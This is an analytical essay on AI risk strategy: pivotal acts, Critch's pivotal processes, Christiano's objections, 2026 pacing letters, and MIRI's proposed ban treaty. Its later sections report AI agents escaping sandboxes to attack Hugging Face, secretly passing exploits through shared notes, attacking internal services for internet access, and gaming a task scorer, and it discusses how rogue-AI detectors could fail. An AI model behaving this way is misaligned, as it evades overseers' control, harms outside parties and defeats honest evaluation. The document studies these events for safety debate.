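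### What "burn all GPUs" means

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this, because the AI would have to send tiny machines to hunt down chips in an enormously complicated environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and calls it a mild overestimate. He chose it because all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss respectably, and he can at least deny that this one is his plan.

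Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking whether each could align a system able to shut down every GPU. He finds that many clever proposals fail because they apply only to systems too weak to do this. The test is fair if the fifth premise is true. But if a collection of weaker measures would be enough, a method that aligns only moderately capable systems could still be very valuable.

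### From the record to the pivotal act

*AGI Ruin* came out six months after WebGPT, nine months before ChatGPT's plugins and four years before the breaches of 2026, so it cannot have relied on most of the containment record. The argument from that record to a pivotal act is therefore partly a reconstruction, and no one appears to have published it in this form. By April 2022, Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI laboratories to shut down their competitors by force, but they argued from the danger of AGI, not from any failed sandbox.

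The record can be used to support the first and third premises. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first, though not in the way Yudkowsky argued for it, since OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw and did not need to persuade a gatekeeper. The attack suggests that a box can fail against systems far weaker than those he had in mind. Companies that would not keep their chatbots off the internet seem unlikely to hold back together for long, which supports the third premise.

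The record provides little evidence about the fifth premise, on which most of the argument depends, because a sandbox leak cannot show that only an overwhelmingly powerful AI could stop other developers. The sixth step would follow even if containment worked perfectly. A developer that kept a superintelligence safely contained would be in the same position as the owner of the sponge, because its competitors could still build one without containing it. Containment would help only if the operators could use the AI's output to stop those competitors, and according to item 30 they could not do so safely.

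### What the intention does to an institution

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* appeared in April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky's essay. It answers an argument Critch had heard in conversation from dozens of people. He asks the reader to imagine an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. It might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck their chips, or generate media campaigns to get the projects closed by legal means. It might also show that it could do such things and threaten to do them.

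The institution would have to recruit people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust one another as well as neighbouring organisations, which would then refuse to work with them. As the team grew and people came and went, a new colleague with ordinary opinions might seem likely to betray the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would want to use it before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence, and in their hurry they might do something that increased the danger.

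The plan would also change how competitors behave, even if nobody carried it out, because employees who move between companies take what they know with them. Once other developers learned that one laboratory meant to destroy their hardware, they would have a strong reason to build AGI first, to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about safety. They might also fear for their lives, since a raid on a data centre can go wrong. Critch expects frightened people in a race to take more risks, so a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe would make one more likely. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that such a laboratory's own chief executive should be nervous, because developers willing to invade other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their employer.

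These are predictions with no example to support them, because Critch found that none of the successful laboratories had such a plan. They are plausible descriptions of how people behave under threat. But developers were racing fiercely by 2026 without any known plan to attack one another, so giving up the intention to perform a pivotal act would remove only one cause of the race. Yudkowsky's argument is also hard to answer by pointing only to bad consequences. If everybody dies unless someone performs a pivotal act, an unpleasant and paranoid laboratory may be worth accepting, so Critch also has to show that the act is unnecessary.

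### The inference that Critch rejects

Critch summarizes the argument he had been hearing as three claims. First, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. Second, if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others. Critch accepts the first claim. He also accepts the second, except that he would say "the world", rather than "the group", allows the other projects to continue.

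Critch thinks that change makes it easy to see the flaw in the reasoning, which is to assume that the developer must do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably have built other things that surprise people. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch does not want to leave the work to governments alone, and expects companies to supply advice and infrastructure.

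He thinks humanity should have devices that could quickly disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country built one unsafely. But he objects to letting AGI developers plan and build them, because invading other people's property is dangerous enough without an AGI in charge of it, and that AGI might be deceiving its makers.

One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." He argued that when most of the world is not worried about AGI, someone who is worried gains nothing by calling it a job for the United Nations unless he can make the United Nations care. The reader agreed with Critch that unilateral action is dangerous but denied that its advocates had committed a fallacy. He thought they were much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing institutions.

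This reply is largely right about the logic. The three lines become a far better argument with the added premise that nobody else will stop the dangerous projects in time. Yudkowsky supplies this premise in item 7, where he remarks that other actors do not want the problem solved and are about as capable as those who do. Critch has found a missing premise about politics, which advocates of pivotal acts had been treating as too obvious to mention. Another reader, in a description Critch liked, called the choice a matter of degree. A developer with unlimited technical ability would need nobody's consent, and a leader with unlimited political power would need no special technology. Any realistic strategy needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other.

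### The pivotal process

In his second post, published on 17 June 2022, Critch responds directly to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if any single act big enough to save the world is bound to be unsafe, people should not encourage anyone to attempt one alone.

Critch still wants humanity to change course, and calls the change a "pivotal outcome". He proposes to reach it through a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions each do a part. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet far more secure and use a network of pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies designed and built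 the emitters and each state decided to install them on its own territory.

Critch prefers the process because it can proceed piece by piece, so no single mistake changes the whole world at once. He also argues that it should be easier in some respects, because the participants would not constantly alarm everyone else or have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He admits that coordinating so many actors is very difficult, and he does not predict that humanity will succeed. He claims only that trying is safer and more practical than having one laboratory try to do it all.

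Yudkowsky replied beneath the post, asking Critch to define "way more secure" and say whether it meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could ever break into it. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". A proposal can sound less frightening because it is vague, and nobody can judge whether Critch's is gentler until he says what it involves.

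Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, so the reply partly misses his point about who should build it. But it does show a limit to what a process can achieve. Countries that install emitters voluntarily have consented to them, which matters a great deal, but countries that refuse are in much the same position as the victims of a pivotal act. If a single holdout could destroy the world, somebody would eventually have to coerce it.

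The immune system also raises the problem of containment again on a global scale. In the same discussion, one commenter described four possible ways to build a detector of rogue AI. A crude detector that acted quickly would shut down nearly every computer, while a crude one that acted slowly would let a rogue AI go unnoticed. A precise detector that nobody updated would have to be right from the beginning about AI systems that did not yet exist. A precise one that engineers kept updating would give an intruder a chain of software and people to attack.

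A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems thought the danger of hacking was exaggerated. He sketched a design in which many simple machines inspect network traffic and can send only fixed types of message to an isolated supervisor. A person reviews each alarm before anything happens. But he conceded that the system could fail even if nobody hacked it, by not recognising a rogue AI, and he doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described anything a machine could detect. The person who reviews an alarm may also misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

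### Whether a process is safer

The longest defence of pivotal acts in that discussion came from a commenter who wanted people to look for acts less destructive than melting GPUs. He thought they should choose a process instead if the search showed that a process was most likely to work, but he objected to ruling out acts beforehand. He argued that long chains of steps and participants can hide the part of a plan that saves the world, which makes its flaws harder to find. They can also delay a careful project until a careless one overtakes it.

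He also pointed out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to suffer one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped laboratories from using tests it had not approved. This reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests harmed far more people. An AI laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may likewise be safer only in the first sense. Critch's arguments mostly concern the disasters that the laboratory would cause. Comparing the two strategies also requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts, and the two sides start from very different estimates.

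Another participant replied that the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook small changes that add up. A measure with an 80% chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously would not count as pivotal, he said, but several such measures might change the whole industry. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether history changes gradually or abruptly.

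### Christiano's disagreement

Two days after Critch's second post, Christiano (2022) responded to the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said. He thought that AI had a good chance of taking power from humanity irreversibly, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that governments might well respond uselessly even if everyone accepted the danger. He also agreed that "Don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to carry out, because countries have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The pandemic had lowered his confidence further.

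Christiano nevertheless considers a pivotal act performed with AI "misguided". He thinks that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI might do, and use up what he calls the "free energy", the easy opportunities for growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. For example, an AI that had already repaired weaknesses in the world's computers would leave fewer for a later, hostile AI.

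This objection is to the fifth premise, and it depends on a different forecast of how AI will develop. Yudkowsky imagines a sudden jump to systems that can overpower humanity. Christiano expects that before any AI can build deadly molecular machines, others will have done slightly less impressive things, including useful work on alignment. He also rejects the claim in item 30 that people could not check such work, arguing that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to find one. If he is right, the leading developers will have a period in which AI is strong enough to help them but too weak to defeat them. Small measures would then have time to accumulate, which a sudden jump would not allow.

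Christiano, who calls the plan toxic, also objects that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give one laboratory overwhelming force. The laboratory would use this force for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers, but could also use it to dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks they would respond more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky expects.

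Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about ordinary politics. A successful international restriction on AI would be historically unusual, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 5% chance of aligning a sufficiently powerful AI at the first attempt, and that its pivotal act would then succeed half the time. The plan would have a 2.5% chance of success, and its failure would often kill everyone. A campaign for a treaty would be the better choice even if it had only a 3% chance. Someone who prefers the pivotal act must therefore be extremely confident that politics will fail, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

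This is the most effective objection to the sixth step, because it uses Yudkowsky's own pessimism about alignment. The harder it is to align a powerful AI, the less attractive it is to choose a plan that depends on an aligned one. Yudkowsky could reply that every available plan is nearly hopeless, and *AGI Ruin* often reads that way, but then his argument does not favour a pivotal act over a treaty.

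### When a delay counts

Part of the dispute was about what "pivotal act" means. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon complained on LessWrong that people were using the term for anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades. The original definition, from 2015, covers only actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its author had expected people to stretch it, because anyone who wants to do a fairly easy piece of research can argue that it might somehow contribute to saving the world. One of the original examples of a pivotal act is copying human researchers into computers, where they could do decades or centuries of alignment work without having to hurry.

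This definition is wider than the usual picture of a pivotal act as an attack on other people's hardware, and the copied researchers would not have to harm anyone. One reader still wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to imagine heroic deeds. He pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection. Soldiers storming the control room at Chernobyl might have prevented the disaster, but nobody would design a safety system that way. A defender answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that relying on general rules about complicated systems could be fatal if AGI is an exception. Raemon said he was confused about the whole question. He suggested that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than weaken it, but he wanted to keep its requirement that a set of plans must together be enough to escape the period of danger.

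The same discussion produced a useful test of whether a delay is pivotal. If somebody has a plan that will make the world safe provided humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then an action that gives humanity those six years is pivotal. Without such a plan, the action only postpones the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's third premise is therefore true of restraint by itself, but much less damaging to restraint that gives people time to finish something else.

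### The calls to pace development in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested some of these claims. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow AI down. It began with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Willison counted 1,324 soon afterwards, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees of Meta, formerly Facebook, signed even though Yudkowsky had named the company's laboratory in 2022 as one whose leaders openly despised talk of AGI safety.

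The letter asks for less than its title suggests. According to Fortune (2026), it states that the world lacks the technical means and the institutions to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, endorsed the request but pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it would not change the present speed of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the employees turned to Washington because many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) observed that three weeks later there was still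 no formal agreement to slow down.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and about the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him admitting that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

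Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also expressed support, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

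By December the companies had taken some steps, mostly separately. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, but that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

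Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes another Anthropic rule, which bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and OpenAI had released a new version of Astra in November.

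The events of 2026 give some support to Critch, who had predicted that surprising capabilities would win over influential outsiders before anyone built AGI. They persuaded many people, including the heads of competing companies, without anyone having to threaten anybody's hardware. But persuasion had produced very little joint action in the four months after the letter. Only the promise of evaluators clearly spread from one leading company to another, and it does not itself slow anything down. Amodei concluded that only a law could bring wide compliance, which concedes that voluntary pacing had not been enough.

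The test is only partial because hardly anyone tried to compel a slowdown. Critch's process includes states, and the most important state declined to take part. Its refusal is evidence for the pessimism in item 7, though a few months is a short time to judge international politics. Nobody had an aligned AI with which to attempt a pivotal act, so the refusal is not evidence that one would have gone better.

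Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised an objection to Amodei's plan that resembles Christiano's worry about a laboratory with overwhelming force. In a complaint reproduced by Freedom Bunker, he said that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also feared that the leading companies would write rules to exclude their competitors. A pivotal process with several independent authorities would partly answer the first point, but it would be slower.

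The second and third premises assume that other developers keep advancing while the leader waits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. On this account, the leader's restraint also slows its followers, which gives more time than Yudkowsky's premises suggest. That time would still be limited, since followers would make some progress without copying.

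The remaining disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies take most of the computing power they now use to improve capabilities and put it to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. Their colleague Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's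 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

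## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the same record as a case for a ban

Lifland's preference for a negotiated halt is close to what Yudkowsky has demanded since 2023. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay mentioned a worldwide halt only as an exception to its argument. He and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded in 2000, now want governments to ban everyone from building a superintelligence. They cite the failure of containment as part of their case, while others cite the same record to argue for a pivotal act or against regulation.

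### Two answers about the box

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give two answers to people who propose keeping an AI in a box. The first is "They won't." Fifteen years ago, the two say, sceptics assured them that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom, an idea they now find "rather quaint". They argue that connected AI is so profitable that people will build it into much of the economy, where nobody could monitor it all. If one company did constrain its AI too tightly to act, the future would belong to a more reckless developer's AI.

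Their second answer, "It wouldn't work if they did," is the old trade-off between safety and usefulness. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine built by aliens with good reason to trick us. They think alignment could work in principle but see no way to box an unaligned AI and still get good results from it.

The two answers would support different laws. If the only problem were that companies won't isolate their models, a government could order them to. Yudkowsky and Soares think isolation would fail anyway, so they have to ask for a ban on building superintelligent AI.

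The book's web page on boxing AI does not argue for a ban. To reach that conclusion from the page, a reader would also have to accept that nobody will align a superintelligence in time and that one cautious company changes little by stopping alone. MIRI's staff have argued for both claims elsewhere.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, finds the book exasperating but agrees with it about containment. The reviewer doubts that anyone would follow even a perfect plan by security experts for containing a superintelligence, since people already paste long stretches of AI output into their own computers and run it unsupervised.

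### From a pivotal act to a prohibition

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which Yudkowsky published in *TIME* that March, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. An open letter had just proposed a six-month moratorium, and Yudkowsky replied that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He wanted states to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote that he had felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that outsiders, on first hearing that AI might kill everyone, suggest not building it.

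MIRI changed its own work to match. It originally aimed to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after he decided he had been completely wrong. By the end of 2020, Soares thought the research MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come before research. That May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believed nothing less would be enough.

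The book brought this demand to a general audience in 2025. That November, members of MIRI's technical governance team turned it into a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

### What changed after 2022

The draft agreement is meant to bring about the exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, a worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software. He no longer relied on a pivotal act.

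Bourgon explains that MIRI had, until recently, placed much more hope in a solution that went through an aligned AI, because an international agreement would obviously be hard to get and enforce. Then its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time fell further, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Meanwhile, its hope in public persuasion rose. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking his guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

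That second estimate rose only a little. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon writes, but every other plan MIRI knows of looks even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the institute as more hopeful about international agreements only "relatively speaking". So MIRI thought a ban somewhat more feasible than before, but chose it mainly because the alternatives looked worse. Christiano had compared the pivotal act with a treaty in much the same way. The signs that encouraged MIRI showed that people would listen, but not that governments would stop a profitable industry. In 2026 the American president refused a much milder slowdown.

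Yudkowsky also changed his account of why others obstruct a solution. In 2022 he assumed that the other actors did not want the problem solved. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, he and Soares attribute this unwillingness to a failure to understand the danger. They think leaders who expected a superintelligence to kill them and their children would sign a treaty and help enforce it, which would make stopping the race realistic. They leave open whether leaders will ever come to believe this.

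MIRI's members have different hopes for what would follow a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first make humans smarter, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and suggest lifting its restrictions after alignment researchers have had years of proven success and other conditions are met.

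### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs. They measure size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could again train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, though people could keep using both.

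Yudkowsky and Soares publish a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which also caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. They describe such numbers as best guesses that need more study.

Verification begins with the chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the treaty on the book's website, states would have 120 days to move their chips into such facilities. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the treaty's executive council approved the inspection.

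Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that the industry's large size makes monitoring possible, but warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could end that possibility within a few years.

The drafters also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would let a cheat do more with a few chips. Sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, would need roughly four years at half their rated speed to perform 10^24 operations, so they are not much use to a cheat at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24 run with one eighty-first of the operations, which the same sixteen chips would finish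 in about 18 days. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they would ban work that makes general AI more capable or that would help people evade inspectors, such as methods for training a model on scattered computers. To check compliance, they would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which they think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A later paper from the same team, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how to verify such a ban but leaves open exactly which research it should cover. Governments would have to decide the ban's scope before inspectors could enforce it,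 and researchers with ordinary commercial projects would have good reason to dispute that scope.

The drafters believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. But they say the political will does not exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence between governments.

### Whether anyone would obey

A critic can use the ban advocates' first answer about boxing to argue against them: companies would not isolate their models when doing so would have lost them some customers, so they are unlikely to obey a ban that threatens their whole business.

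Supporters of a ban reply that it would bind all developers at once, so a company that obeyed would not fall behind. Scher and colleagues say developers are stuck in a collective action problem, and mention that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. The reply is good as far as it goes, because the containment record shows only what companies did without such a rule.

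But a ban also creates a new incentive to cheat, because a developer that continues in secret after everyone else has stopped has no competitors. A government can respond with inspections and penalties within its own country if it can enforce them, but no higher authority exists to do this between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on others, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

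Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a state which understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because the superintelligence it built would destroy it too. They concede that leaders would be tempted if they thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. To stop such a leader, they would rely on pressure from the other powers and, if necessary, military force. They point out that the world has managed nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years, and that the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

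The nuclear precedent is less comforting than they suggest. They acknowledge in the notes to their own treaty that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world survived those failures, but on the book's premises it would not survive a single failure of a ban on superintelligence. The Argument's reviewer adds that the United States cannot stop the sale of its valuable AI chips to its main rival. Aaron Scher, the draft agreement's lead author, says in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that similar measures exist for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but he warns his audience not to think of the proposal as normal.

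Enforcing a ban would also revive some of the objections to the pivotal act. The treaty on the book's website would allow states to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, even in a country that had never signed. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from individual violence because people can predict lawful force and so avoid it. Enforcement under a treaty would differ in this way from a laboratory burning its competitors' chips without warning. It would also answer part of Christiano's worry about private power, though it would be less reassuring to a country that had rejected the treaty.

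Readers of the *TIME* article argued about the same point. One recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither raid had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which would not be true of a raid on a Chinese data centre.

### How certain the danger has to be

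The claim that no well-informed leader would cheat depends on near-certainty that a superintelligence would kill its makers. Jakub Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, that the book does not justify such certainty. He says it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

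Kraus objects that the book's argument about alignment relies on analogies, especially with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce and left them with a taste for ice cream. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can pause it, run tests and make corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can learn little from tests on weak systems about one strong enough to kill everybody. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between weak and strong systems, and that without such a break people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus also thinks that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could block several steps in the book's story of an AI takeover.

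In that story, nobody suspects an AI of causing the cyberattacks and the plague it sets off. Kraus finds this implausible, and the events of 2026 partly support this view. Hugging Face recognised within days that an AI system had attacked it, but the first break-in by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, so the book's assumption is not absurd.

Kraus does not dismiss the danger, and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Scher and colleagues also argue from a lower figure than the book's, and say a 10% chance should be enough to make governments act. A chance that size may well justify a treaty, but it gives less support for enforcing one by force. Suppose a president believes that a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a particular foreign data centre has a 20% chance of producing one. Destroying it would remove a 2% chance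 of extinction, which the president would have to weigh against the chance of starting a nuclear war. If the president were certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, the same raid would remove a 20% chance. One reader of the *TIME* article, who put the risk of catastrophe below 20%, thought that accepting a much greater risk of nuclear war made sense at Yudkowsky's odds but was "absolutely insane" at lower ones.

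## Alignment in place of containment

Advocates of a ban want to prevent a dangerous AI from existing. Many people in the field expect developers to keep building more capable systems anyway, so they want to make the systems themselves safe. They reason that an AI is useful only if it can act on the world, so its operators have to give it access, and the public's safety then depends on what the AI is trying to do. The breaches of 2026 strengthened this argument for writers who saw them mainly as failures of alignment and considered the leaky sandboxes a lesser problem.

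### When a test has failed

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a developer has failed as soon as its model tries to escape onto the internet or attack a target it should recognize as real, whether or not the attempt succeeds. He also counts it as a failure when a model reasons its way to the conclusion that a real target is simulated, as he thinks Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests.

Suppose two companies each run a thousand tests. At the first, agents attack the sandbox in two hundred tests, and it holds every time. At the second, someone has left the internet connection open, but no agent uses it for anything outside its task. If the standard is containment, the first company has done well and the second has been careless. By Mowshowitz's standard, the first company has the worse problem, because its next model may make the same attempts with more skill.

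His standard also changes what a developer should do after a breach. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* describes OpenAI patching its sandbox while the model kept finding other ways out. He argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must correct the training that produces the behaviour. "We do not know how to do that," he adds. He would even avoid protections that work silently, because a developer that never learns of an attempt will keep trusting the model.

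OpenAI's own account gives him some support. According to a talk its staff gave at Black Hat, a security conference, models in training could read one another's notes for about two months before the July repair. Training had probably rewarded them for solving tasks with shared exploits. Wiping the notes did not undo that training, and agents found a new way to exchange messages within two days.

### Obedience and misalignment

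Other people deny that the models were misaligned at all. Scientific American quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who says of the agent that attacked Hugging Face, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the agent cheated in order to complete its task.

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, accepts many of the facts behind this view: the test invited hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's guardrails and may have built the test environment badly. But he thinks misalignment was always going to look like this. In the field's most famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction and converts the whole world into paperclips.

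Alexander attributes the behaviour to how companies train their models. After a language model learns to predict text, companies train it on tasks such as coding and hacking and reward it for success. He expects this training to give the model the goals of succeeding at the task in front of it, repeating whatever brought success in the past, and gaining abilities that make it more successful in general. As an example of repetition, he cites GPT-5.1, which silently opened a calculator and added 1+1 in about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator.

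METR's later finding about the scorer fits Alexander's explanation at least as well as the early story about an answer key does, because those agents were trying to get credit for the task.

In the Black Hat account, the trouble at OpenAI began when a model had to fill in a spreadsheet with information from web links but had no internet access, and it tried to attack an internal service to get some. This is better evidence about alignment in ordinary use than a hacking test with the guardrails off. The task was impossible, and Redwood Research notes that the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July had usually been given impossible tasks too. Models may therefore behave well as long as honest work can succeed, but customers will also give their agents tasks where it can't.

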